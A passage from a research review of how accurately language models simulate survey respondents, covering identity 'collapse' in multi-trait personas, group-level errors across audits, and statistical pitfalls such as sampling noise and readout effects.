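| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

The three-trait test compared the sum of all three errors with each single trait and each pair to find the best match. The three-error sum was the best match in 8% to 10% of cases, close to the 6.6% expected from a fully collapsed model and far below the 67.2% expected from one that added the errors perfectly. One of the pairs was the best match in 52% to 66% of cases, and one of the single traits in about a third.

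The two-trait test may be flawed because it counts one error twice. The models are already wrong about the average American, by nearly as much as they are about a two-trait group. Both single-trait errors include this shared error, so adding them makes the sum a worse prediction than it should be. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore reran the test with the shared error subtracted once. This fairer version still shows heavy collapse, with an index between 0.80 and 0.95 across all the models. GPT-4o-mini's single-trait rate fell to 73.6% and its index to 0.80.

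"Collapse" here can mean anything from a model ignoring a trait completely to giving it a small weight, because the contest cannot distinguish between these cases.

### Real groups combine almost additively

The contest is a valid test only if the effects of two traits on real opinions add, because otherwise a model that used both traits correctly would have no reason to produce the sum of two errors. Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked this with a similar contest on the survey data, using each group's departure from the national average instead of a model's error. The sum of the two single-trait departures won 44.4% of 236,752 contests, all involving groups of at least 100 people. Even in a simulated population where opinions added exactly, sampled at the same group sizes, the sum won only 49.3%. For groups of at least 200, it won 47.8% in the survey data and 52.5% in the simulation.

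The sum won 9.3% of the same contests when they used the differences between GPT-4o-mini's estimates and its estimate for the average American. It would have won 29.7% if the model had added the identities' effects perfectly, with the same level of noise. This comparison is useful because it scores people and the model by the same rule and does not depend on the model's errors.

The paper also fits each two-trait result as a weighted combination of the two single-trait results. Among people, each weight has a median of 0.95, while the models' two weights sum to about 1, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos call an "identity budget" of one trait. But the human weights describe departures from the national average, and the model weights describe errors. If a model overstated agreement by 10 points for every persona but otherwise combined traits perfectly, its two-trait error would equal each of its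 single-trait errors, and the weights would have to sum to 1. A large part of the models' real errors is shared across personas, so the sum of the weights is weak evidence of whether they combine traits.

Real groups also differ more from the national average when they are defined by more traits. After subtracting sampling noise, the average squared distance was 0.0082 for one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. This is a 2.5-fold increase, or about 1.6-fold in unsquared distance. The increase is compatible with additivity, because two departures in the same direction add up to a larger one. The researchers found no extra departure beyond the sum. On average, two-trait groups were very slightly closer to the national average than addition predicts.

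### Which trait the models keep

In a collapsed case, the trait a model keeps is the one whose error best matches the two-trait error. A model that can use only one trait should keep the one that matters more to real opinion, meaning the one whose group is further from the national average on that question. The eight models kept that trait 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. Party was the only trait they kept noticeably more often when it mattered more.

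Rennard and Xypolopoulos pooled results from the five models with full coverage and compared how often the models kept each trait with how often that trait was the more important one. The models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than its importance warranted, and religion 5 points less often. They kept gender 12.5 points more often than warranted, and income 3 points more often. The models kept race too rarely on all 15 topics, including by 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues.

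GPT-4o-mini's results for particular groups look even more lopsided. The shortfall was 19 points for Black and Asian respondents, 21 for atheists, 22 for Hispanic respondents and 23 for Jewish respondents. White respondents had a surplus of 16 points, Protestants 6 and Catholics 4.

Most of this pattern would appear even if the models chose at random. White respondents make up most of the sample, so their opinions are always close to the national average, and race is seldom the more important trait in a profile such as "white Republican". Random choice would keep each trait half the time, which is too often for "white" and not often enough for "Black", given how much each matters. Sampling noise adds to the effect by making small groups look further from the average than they are. The models' choices were close to random, with the pooled rates for pairs of traits mostly between 43% and 53%,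 so these shortfalls do not show that the models single out minority identities. The consequence for Black Republicans is much the same whether or not the models single them out, because race often matters most to their answers and the model often drops it.

The models' answers alone, without any human data, give better evidence that the models underweight race and religion. When two traits are compared on how well they explain the simulated answers' departures from the model's average American, age explains more in 63% of its comparisons, race in 39% and religion in 35%. Party explains more than either race or religion over 70% of the time, but usually explains less than age, education or income. Two open models already underweight race before developers tune them to follow instructions.

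The newest models differ in which traits they favour. On the two waves that all the models answered, the shortfall for race was 7.3 points in the older models, 6.2 in GPT-5.5 and 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5. Gender had a shortfall of 1 point in GPT-5.5 on those waves and a surplus of only 2.3 points in the older models, so the 12.5-point figure for gender depends partly on the choice of topics.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) used different data and also found that models lose differences between racial and religious groups. The researchers gave eleven open-weight models up to 15 traits of a real respondent and eight of that person's earlier answers, then asked for the person's answer to another question. The data came from the Pew wave on economic inequality and the American part of the 2023 International Social Survey Programme, which asked about national identity. For each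 real difference between two groups, the researchers calculated what fraction of it the simulated respondents showed.

The median model reproduced 71% of the real difference between income groups in the Pew data. On questions about attitudes, it reproduced none of the typical difference between religious groups, and in the other survey it reproduced 1% of the difference between ethnic origins. Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists were more likely to say this. A statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted to other respondents' answers recovered 45% to 67% of the religious and ethnic differences from the same information.

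When GPT-4o-mini was given race or religion alone, its answers shifted about as much as real opinion does. In 15-trait profiles, race and religion had almost no effect, which fits the idea that models lose the effects of these traits when combining them with others. The comparison is loose, though, because Wang and colleagues used different models and a less reliable measure, the probabilities the models assigned to each answer option.

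### Single traits, total error and spread

The models were also wrong about single traits. The next table gives the average total variation distance between a group defined by one trait and the whole population.

| Trait | Real respondents | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |

GPT-4o-mini made the differences by gender and party nearly twice as large as they really are, but got the size of those by race and religion about right. Party was the most important trait in its answers on 12 of the 15 topics. Among real people, religion led on most topics, race on crime and the economy, and party only on the political waves. Race and religion probably lead by somewhat less than the table suggests, because both traits include small groups and sampling noise inflates their distances.

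Adding traits did not make the simulations more accurate. For the reason given earlier, halving Rennard and Xypolopoulos's split-half figures gives a rough estimate of how much error comes from the survey.

| Traits in the persona | GPT-4o-mini's error | Error of a perfect simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.212 | 0.040 | 0.172 |
| Two | 0.238 | 0.060 | 0.178 |
| Three | 0.269 | 0.074 | 0.195 |

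The raw error grows by 0.057 between one trait and three, and more than half of that growth is sampling noise. Subtracting the noise from the raw error gives only an approximate result, because distances do not subtract exactly and the split-half figures come only from groups of at least 40. Still, even for a single trait, GPT-4o-mini's error is several times what sampling noise can explain.

Better models made smaller errors but were no better at combining traits. GPT-4o's error ranged from 0.171 to 0.188, and Mistral-7B's from 0.329 to 0.356. On the two waves that GPT-5.5 answered, its error was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's, but the two models' single-trait rates were nearly the same.

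At present, collapse barely reduces accuracy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos added together GPT-4o-mini's separate estimates for each trait, which forces both traits into the result, and the average error rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. The same addition works well with real single-group figures, so the problem is the model's inaccurate estimates for single traits. Those errors are more urgent for someone who needs a usable estimate. Collapse matters more for the goal of representing combined identities, since a persona described as a Black Republican may represent Republicans in general.

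The simulated groups also disagreed among themselves more than real groups do. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over the options. GPT-4o-mini's answers exceeded the entropy of real answers by 0.18 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) for groups with one trait, 0.21 for two and 0.23 for three. On a yes-or-no question, 0.17 nats is the difference between an 80–20 split and a 60–40 split. About half of the excess comes from the option "Refused", which GPT-4o-mini assigned to 5.1% of its hypothetical population, while only 0.7% of real people refused. Without that option, the excess was 0.09 to 0.13 nats.

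Asking a model to divide 1,000 people among the answer options lets it represent disagreement within a group, and GPT-4o-mini overestimated that disagreement. Kim and colleagues instead found too little variation, probably mostly because they asked each persona only once.

### Prompts and readouts that did not help

Asking a model to divide 1,000 people among answer options is unusual, so the researchers checked whether the task caused the collapse. They also had models answer as one person at a time, with about ten simulated people per group and question, and separately recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. Across five model families and all three methods, a single trait won 75.3% to 83.4% of contests.

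Changes to the instructions had little effect either:

| Change | Model | Single-trait rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording instead of an expert role | Gemma-2-9B | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Wording that asks for individual people | Gemma-2-9B | 74.9% | 72.8% |
| Instruction to combine both identities | GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Instruction to combine both identities | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 83.1% |
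| Step-by-step reasoning first | GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7% | 85.5% |

The two direct remedies had no effect on GPT-4o-mini and made Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse. When the order of the traits in the prompt was reversed, Gemma-2-9B kept the same trait in 76% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 88%, so the models were not simply keeping whichever trait came first. Most of these prompt tests used one survey wave and two models, and none varied the order of the answer options. The results make a simple prompt fix unlikely for the models tested, but the tests did not cover richer personas, such as those based on long interviews.

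Memorisation could also produce something like collapse. OpinionQA publishes figures for single groups but not for combinations, so a model that recalled the nearest published figure would seem to have dropped a trait. If memorisation were the cause, collapse should be more common where the model's single-group estimates are accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided GPT-4o-mini's contests into thirds by that accuracy and found nearly the same single-trait rate in each (78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%). Memorisation therefore does not explain the pattern, though it may improve some of the estimates.

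### Why rare combinations seem harder than they are

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that, when generating text, models were 9.7% less steerable toward "incongruous" personas than toward congruous ones. An incongruous persona pairs a demographic group with a view that is uncommon in it. This is roughly what one would expect if models do worst on unusual people, such as Republican atheists.

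The raw survey errors seem consistent with this. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how unusual a pair of traits is by dividing the share of people who have both by the share expected if the traits were unrelated. The ratio was as low as 0.14 for combinations such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, and the profiles with the lowest ratios had the highest errors.

But rare combinations also have few real respondents, so their sampling noise floor is higher. For a group of n people in which a share pᵢ chooses option i, the floor is about:

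½ × √(2 ÷ πn) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If opinion splits evenly over four options, this gives 0.15 for a group of 20 people, 0.07 for 100 and 0.015 for 2,000. The average error for Republican atheists was 0.277, and the researchers attribute 0.099 of that to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 is below the average for typical profiles.

After this correction, errors were no higher for unusual profiles than for common ones, and if anything slightly lower. However, the correction is biased toward this result, because it subtracts too much where the model's true error is large and subtracts most from small groups. A check without any correction is therefore more convincing. Among groups of at least 100 people, rarity and error were essentially unrelated (rank correlation of +0.04, not statistically significant).

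The study leaves out any group with fewer than 20 respondents on a question, so it does not test the rarest combinations, which limits its use to policymakers who want to learn about very small groups. The result also does not refute Liu, Diab and Fried, who studied whether generated statements matched the view assigned to a persona. Small survey samples would not obviously create a gap in how well those statements match. Models may well be worse at writing as an unusual person without being worse at estimating how a group of such people answers closed questions.

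### Other experiments and the climate reversal

These results all concern Americans answering closed questions in English between 2017 and 2021. The prompts did not give the year, so some of the models' error may reflect real changes in opinion since then. This affects the accuracy figures more than the contests, which mainly compare a model's errors with each other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not preregister their analysis, although the main results held when they split the waves in half. The evidence on the newest models is the weakest, as it comes from two waves and includes no three-trait personas with party or religion.

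*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding detail to personas can make a model's internal representations of them more alike. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between these representations was 14.38 when the personas had only age and gender, and 9.79 after the researchers added education, decision style and background. Some combinations of traits stayed well separated. In marketing tasks, age and gender alone gave 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. Internal distances are not opinions, but the marketing result supports the finding that longer descriptions do not necessarily help.

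*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied 169 two-trait groups in Mistral-7B, one of the model families in the main experiment. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted distribution by less than 2% of its error. The correlation between how the model arranges groups internally and how much their real answers differ was about 0.6 for combinations of age and party, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion, again the weakest traits.

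One experiment seems to contradict the collapse finding. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models answer 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented Indian personas, who differed in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. For each of 738 pairs of identities, they tested whether the models' ratings departed from the sum of the two identities' separate effects. On average, the ratings did so for only 3.0% of pairs, most prominently combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation.

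Rahul and colleagues also explain why the sum of the separate effects is the right comparison. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. Muslim women are then 5 points from the reference group (√(3² + 4²)), further than either women or Muslims, although the model has only added two separate effects. Many audits would count this as intersectional bias. When Rahul and colleagues applied the same rule to artificial data with no interactions, it flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs.

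Ratings can be additive even if a model collapses identities by ignoring some traits when others are present. Rahul and colleagues estimated each trait's effect from personas that all had six traits. If a model ignored religion whenever other traits were present, religion's estimated effect would be zero and the summed effects would still fit the ratings perfectly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos first prompted models with religion alone, so they could detect that it had an effect by itself but lost it in combination. The tasks also differed, as the first study had models rate described people and the second had them estimate how groups answer a survey.

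The reversed gender difference among Black respondents in the climate survey also seems compatible with near-additivity in people's responses. If the effects of race and gender simply added, the difference between women and men would be the same in every racial group. Women scored 0.043 above men in the whole sample, but perhaps 0.02 below men among Black respondents. The difference among Black respondents therefore departs from additivity by about 0.06, or 0.03 each for Black women and Black men, which corresponds to 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

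Departures of that size cannot be the norm. If they were common and went in no particular direction, the squared distance of two-trait groups would be about 0.0018 (2 × 0.03²) above the additive prediction, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found an average difference of −0.0008. However, that average covers hundreds of thousands of combinations of groups and questions, so one real exception on one topic could easily go unnoticed. The reversal may also be just sampling noise.

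If the exception is real, eliminating collapse would not correct the error that Kim and colleagues found. A simulator that added the effects of race and gender perfectly would still predict that women are more concerned than men by the same amount in every racial group.

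## Audits across many surveys and topics

The results so far come mainly from one climate survey and one American panel. Wider audits find similar errors on many other subjects and show more clearly which groups models estimate least accurately. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Overall, their answers for particular groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

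Nearly all of these audits sort people by one trait at a time. They can show that a model misestimates the opinions of Black adults or people over 60, but not whether its estimates are even less accurate for Black women over 60.

### Why the survey average is hard to beat

Suppose a group's real figure differs from the overall survey figure by d points. Anyone who uses the overall figure for that group will be wrong by exactly d. A model has to estimate the overall figure, which it gets wrong by t, and also the group's difference from it, which it puts at s:

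Error of the survey average = |d|

Error of the model = |t + s − d|

If a group's support for a policy is 6 points above the national average, using that average as the estimate for the group gives an error of 6 points. A model that estimates the difference exactly but overstates everyone's support by 10 points does worse, with an error of 10. A model that estimates national support perfectly is more accurate than the national average only if it places the group between 0 and 12 points above it, so it does worse if it reverses the real difference or more than doubles it.

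The comparison slightly favors the national average, because that average comes from the same survey that supplies the correct answers, while a model's estimates do not. A model can therefore have larger errors than the national average and still capture some of the differences between groups. But an official who already has a good national survey would, on average, get less accurate group estimates by replacing the national figure with the model's estimates. The national figure isn't a good estimate for each group either, because it ignores all differences between them.

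*Population Fidelity* (2026) found the same result in other data. A baseline that predicted the middle of the survey for every demographic group matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 test configurations. The baseline's accuracy ranged from 0.848 to 0.915, where 1 is perfect, so a model could reach 0.85 without using any information about the groups. In 30 configurations, the pattern of differences between simulated groups had essentially no relation to the real pattern.

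In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, giving every single-trait group the whole population's answers would have produced average errors of roughly 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the trait. The average error was 0.212 for GPT-4o-mini and at least 0.171 for GPT-4o.

A survey's overall average is an easier baseline to beat when groups strongly disagree, because it is then a poorer estimate of each group's opinion. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a prediction's accuracy as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. Across 20 demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, using the overall average to predict each group's opinion was as accurate as 36 interviews per group. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents in a set of newer polls, it was only as accurate as 11. On a yes-or-no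 question with opinion split almost evenly, those figures correspond to typical errors of about 8 and 15 percentage points.

For the party groups, models that received no survey results were as accurate as polls of 8 to 35 people, so some of them clearly beat the average. Even a poll of 35 people is very small, with a margin of error of about 17 points.

### The groups with the largest errors

Sampling noise may explain part of Ratto's result for racial and ethnic minorities. It is less likely to explain the result for people with low incomes or less education, because most surveys include many of them.

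In the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared high-quality poll results with the answers of *digital twins*, which are simulated respondents each built from many recorded facts about one real person. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

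Hou and Wang describe what appears to be the same study in their review. It covered three questionnaires from the American Trends Panel and found an average error of about 12 points across nearly 300 questions. With an error that large in the overall figures, the twins would often be less accurate than the survey average, whatever they got right about particular groups.

The most detailed figures for individual groups come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) built personas from 1,500 American adults the firm had surveyed in June 2025, using each person's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Several OpenAI models then answered a question about Donald Trump's job performance as these personas. Their estimates of the overall share giving each answer were off by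 an average of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Morris examined groups only for the most accurate model, GPT-4o-mini, so the group results show the method at its best.

The error averaged 8 points across racial and age groups. Later Verasight publications give higher figures for the same work. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the average above 10 points, and Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, mention errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups.

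The next table sets some of GPT-4o-mini's errors beside the error from using the real overall figures, which were 42% approval and 55% disapproval.

| Group and answer | Real share | Simulated share | Error of the simulation | Error of the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black respondents, disapprove | 70% | 85% | 15 | 15 |
| Young adults, disapprove | 68% | 76% | 8 | 13 |
| Other race, disapprove | 60% | 40% | 20 | 5 |
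| Aged 30 to 44, approve | 37% | 47% | 10 | 5 |

Morris chose these groups as illustrations, so an average across them would mean little. A sample of 1,500 adults probably includes about 180 Black respondents, which gives their figure a margin of error of around 7 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 15-point error.

The model's errors differed between groups. Black respondents were 15 points more likely than the whole sample to disapprove of Trump, and the model widened this difference to 25 points. People aged 30 to 44 approved of him less than the whole sample did, but the model simulated them as approving of him more.

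In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, adding voter-file records and answers about other attitudes to the profiles, and using a better model, did not reliably improve accuracy.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which simulated 340 people, also found larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. On a question about vaccine safety, the average error for Republicans was 0.86 steps on the answer scale for GPT-5.4-mini, 1.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.23 for Gemini 3 Flash. For Democrats it was about 0.6 for all three models. These are errors in predicting individuals, so the gap may not mean that the models represent Republicans less well. Republicans' answers would also be harder to predict if they disagreed with one another about vaccines more than Democrats did.

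Models also differ in which party's views they get wrong. In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated respondents to the 2020 American election survey and to an online survey of political attitudes in China. The table shows how often each model matched the real person's answer to one question from each survey. The American question, with three options, was whether the law should permit abortion. The Chinese question, with four options, was whether a rich person deserves better medical services.

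| Model | Democrats, on abortion | Republicans, on abortion | Low-income Chinese, on medical services |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3 | 59% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 60% | 12% |

GPT-4o matched Republicans much better than Democrats, and DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. On the Chinese question, three of the four models did worse for low-income respondents than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time.

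Qwen2.5 looks far more accurate for this group, but it gave the same answer for 877 of the 878 low-income personas. Its accuracy was 55% because about 55% of the real people held that view. A government that relied on the simulation would conclude that almost all poor citizens agreed, when they were split nearly in half.

There is less evidence on age, and the results do not agree on which age group is hardest to estimate. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to 16 questions with those of 1,482 people interviewed face to face for a Chilean survey in 2024. It made the comparison separately for men and women, urban and rural residents, and four age groups. The match was closest for people aged 45 to 59. In the American vaccine study, the largest errors on one question were for people aged 56 and over.

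The Chilean result may partly reflect how much people in each age group agreed with one another. The researchers measured the match with the F1-score, which combines how often the model is right when it predicts an answer with how many of the people who gave that answer it correctly identifies. The score can be high simply because most people in a group gave the same answer, making it easy to guess.

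### Correct totals from the wrong people

A simulation can match the real total for every question and still consist of people unlike any in the real group. Suppose half the older women in a town want both a new clinic and a new bus route, and the other half want neither. A simulation in which half want only the clinic and half want only the bus route would match both totals, but none of the simulated women would have the same views as a real one.

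Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated respondents cover the full range of real ones, using 100 questions from each of two surveys, the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American election survey. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured the distance from every real person to the nearest simulated one. Their score is the distance within which 95% of real people had a simulated neighbor, divided by the distance within which 95% had another real person as a neighbor. A score of 1 means that the simulation covers the group as well as another sample of real people would. Higher scores mean that it leaves some real people without a close counterpart.

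They also scored two simple statistical methods. One drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question, as if people's views on abortion were unrelated to their views on religion. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
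| The same models after correcting their totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Correlations between questions included | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In the main test, all six models did worse than drawing each answer independently at random. Much of the error came from their wrong totals. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected those, every model did slightly better than the independent draws, so the models' answers did partly reflect which opinions go together. They still did worse than the method that used correlations. The statistical methods had an important advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same people whose answers they were trying to reproduce.

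The six models were mostly small or cheap, and the researchers set the two commercial models to their lowest level of reasoning. Some models that were larger, reasoned more or had a longer record of earlier answers performed nearly as well as the independent draws or better, but none beat the correlation method.

Kumagae and Kaneko ran one of the few audits that include combined groups. They tested 1,333 groups, each with at least 100 real respondents who shared up to eight traits. The scores in the table pool these groups, so they do not show whether coverage was worse for people with particular combinations of traits.

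### Why some studies find compression and others exaggeration

Smith and colleagues found that simulation exaggerated group differences, while Ratto found that it exaggerated them on some topics and compressed them on others. The next table compares these results with those from the earlier experiments.

| Study | Models | Traits compared | Combined groups | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
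| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, four small open models | Nine, including race, gender and ideology | Yes, but some with very few people | Gender difference too small, ideological range too large |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | Eight, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Seven, including race, party and religion | Yes, two or three traits | Gender and party too large alone; traits often lost in combination |
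| Ratto | Three leading models | Sex, age, education, race, income, employment | None reported | Too small or too large, depending on topic |
| Smith and colleagues | Digital twins from more than one model | Race, party and others | None in the main findings | Too large |
| Morris | GPT-4o-mini | Race and age | No | Too large for Black respondents, reversed for some groups |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Claude and Llama models | Political views and other identities | None reported | Too large |
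| Qi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 | Party, ideology, income, education | No | Too little disagreement within groups |
| González-Bustamante and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Age, gender, urban or rural area | No | Measured agreement only |
| Kumagae and Kaneko | Six, mostly small or cheap | Up to eight at once | Yes, but pooled | People too typical or too unusual, depending on model |

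Other studies often leave out combined groups too. *Missing the Margins*, a review of 211 papers, found that 29% reached positive conclusions about how well language models represent people. Of those papers, 30% had not tested the models across several demographic categories or within subcategories.

The topic may explain the conflicting directions. On particular questions about lived experience, such as access to services, Ratto's models erased group differences that the surveys had found. They also exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

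Morris and Leff's results suggest why people's experiences might be difficult for models to estimate. They simulated 2,000 American adults with GPT-5.2, and the estimated share of all adults giving each answer was off by an average of 12.1 percentage points on politics and 23.4 on health care. The error was 2.5 points on a question about restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 30 on whether people had personally received inadequate medical care. News coverage often links political views to particular groups but gives far less information about which groups have received poor medical care.

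Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so topic alone cannot explain the errors. Morris and Leff measured errors for the whole population, so their figures do not show whether the estimated differences between groups were too small or too large.

Another possibility is that models exaggerate traits that have little influence on an opinion and do better with traits that matter more. *When Synthetic Users Fail* gives an example from the General Social Survey. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the real variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explain about 10% of the real variation and 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. The exaggeration is greater where politics has less real influence, but this would also happen if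 the models gave politics about the same weight on both questions.

The climate survey is evidence against a general rule about how models treat weak and strong influences. The models tested on it halved a small gender difference and widened an ideological range that was already large. The Pew panel data also fit the rule poorly, because party and race have effects of similar size among real people, but GPT-4o-mini exaggerated the effect of party and not that of race.

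A narrower explanation fits better, which is that models tend to exaggerate the influence of politics in particular. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes, with much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. This could also help explain why religious and ethnic differences largely disappeared in the long profiles that Wang and colleagues used, since a model that already has a person's party and ideology may give little weight to anything else.

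The way researchers extract answers from a model can also make it understate or overstate differences between groups. A model could estimate exactly how opinion divides in two groups but always give the most likely answer for each. Its answers would then hide any difference between groups that share the same most common answer, and make the groups look completely opposed if their most common answers differ.

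| Real support in group A | Real support in group B | Real difference | Simulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 10 points | 100 points |
| 60% | 90% | 30 points | 0 points |

In the first row, the groups have different majorities, so a small difference becomes total disagreement. In the other row, both majorities say yes, so a large difference disappears. The effect is usually less extreme because most personas have several traits, so the people in a group do not all have the same profile. But Qwen2.5's answers for low-income Chinese respondents come close to this extreme.

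This readout also makes the share of variation that a trait explains hard to interpret. That share is the variation between groups divided by the total variation:

Share explained = between ÷ (between + within)

If the real variation is 10 between groups and 90 within them, the trait explains 10% of the total. If a model gets every group's average right but reduces the variation within groups from 90 to 5, the trait explains 67%, although the groups are no further apart. The result for gender roles could therefore arise even if the model didn't exaggerate the differences between group averages. For confidence in banks, the model would have to lose about 98% of the total variation for this to be the whole explanation, so it probably also placed political groups too far apart.

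Better readouts would not remove all the exaggeration. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found exaggeration with essentially every model and prompt style, including prompts that asked for a whole distribution. Prompts of that kind also produced the exaggerated effect of party in the Pew panel data. A model's stated distribution and its token probabilities can even give different most common answers for the same group, a conflict that *Speak vs. Know* (2026) was designed to measure.

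Shrinking every simulated difference by the same proportion would therefore not fix these estimates. It might reduce the errors for party, but it would increase them for traits whose effects the model already understates, and it would not correct differences that the model reverses. To choose a correction, an analyst needs answers to similar questions from real people in the groups concerned.

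## Tests on votes and on subjective ratings

Votes and ratings provide a second way to test models' estimates for combined identities. A vote for president usually has two realistic answers, so errors are easy to interpret. Ratings of a text are useful because people from several groups judge the same sentence.

### Simulated voters in three presidential elections

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used ordinary silicon sampling to study proposals for AI to represent citizens. They simulated respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020 who had complete profiles and reported voting for one of the two main candidates (3,793, 1,978 and 5,141 people, respectively). Each persona prompt listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics, but not party. Including party would have made the task much easier.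 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B each chose a candidate five times per person, and the majority choice became that person's simulated vote.

The main measure is the *worst-group error*:

Worst-group error = the largest |simulated Democratic share − reported Democratic share| in any group

Both models matched about 85% of individual votes in 2020. Claude's overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points, and Llama's by only 1.4. But both overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by nearly 14 points, although the survey included only 89 of them. The error for Black voters was within 1 point.

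The errors for gender and education are based on far more people. Claude's estimates were 8.5 to 10.6 points too Republican for men in every election and 3.3 to 8.6 points too Democratic for women, so the gender gap it predicted was about three times the real one. Its estimates were also 4.7 to 10.8 points too Republican for voters with a high school education or less. Llama erred in the same direction for men and for less-educated voters. Repeating the question did not help, because Claude gave the same vote all five times for over 99% of people.

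### Splitting race by a second trait

The worst-group error ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 for race alone and from 0.10 to 0.23 when the researchers split each racial group by gender, age or education.

| Model and election | Race | Race and gender | Race and age | Race and education | Shuffle test for gender (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2012 | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.010 |
| Claude, 2016 | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.184 | 0.025 |
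| Claude, 2020 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.203 | 1.00 |
| Llama, 2012 | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.216 | 0.077 |
| Llama, 2016 | 0.127 | 0.212 | 0.111 | 0.212 | 0.030 |
| Llama, 2020 | 0.136 | 0.170 | 0.231 | 0.164 | 0.72 |

Some of this rise is automatic. A group's error is the weighted average of its subgroups' errors, so at least one subgroup must be at least as far off as the whole group. The largest error can fall only when a subgroup is excluded for having fewer than 30 people, which probably explains the one decrease in the table. Smaller subgroups also have more sampling noise, and the largest error tends to come from the noisiest of them.

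Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras used a shuffle test to see how much of the rise for race and gender came from small samples:

1. Keep every respondent's race, reported vote and simulated vote.
2. Within each racial group, reassign the gender labels at random. The subgroup sizes stay the same, but "Hispanic men" is now a random selection of Hispanic respondents.
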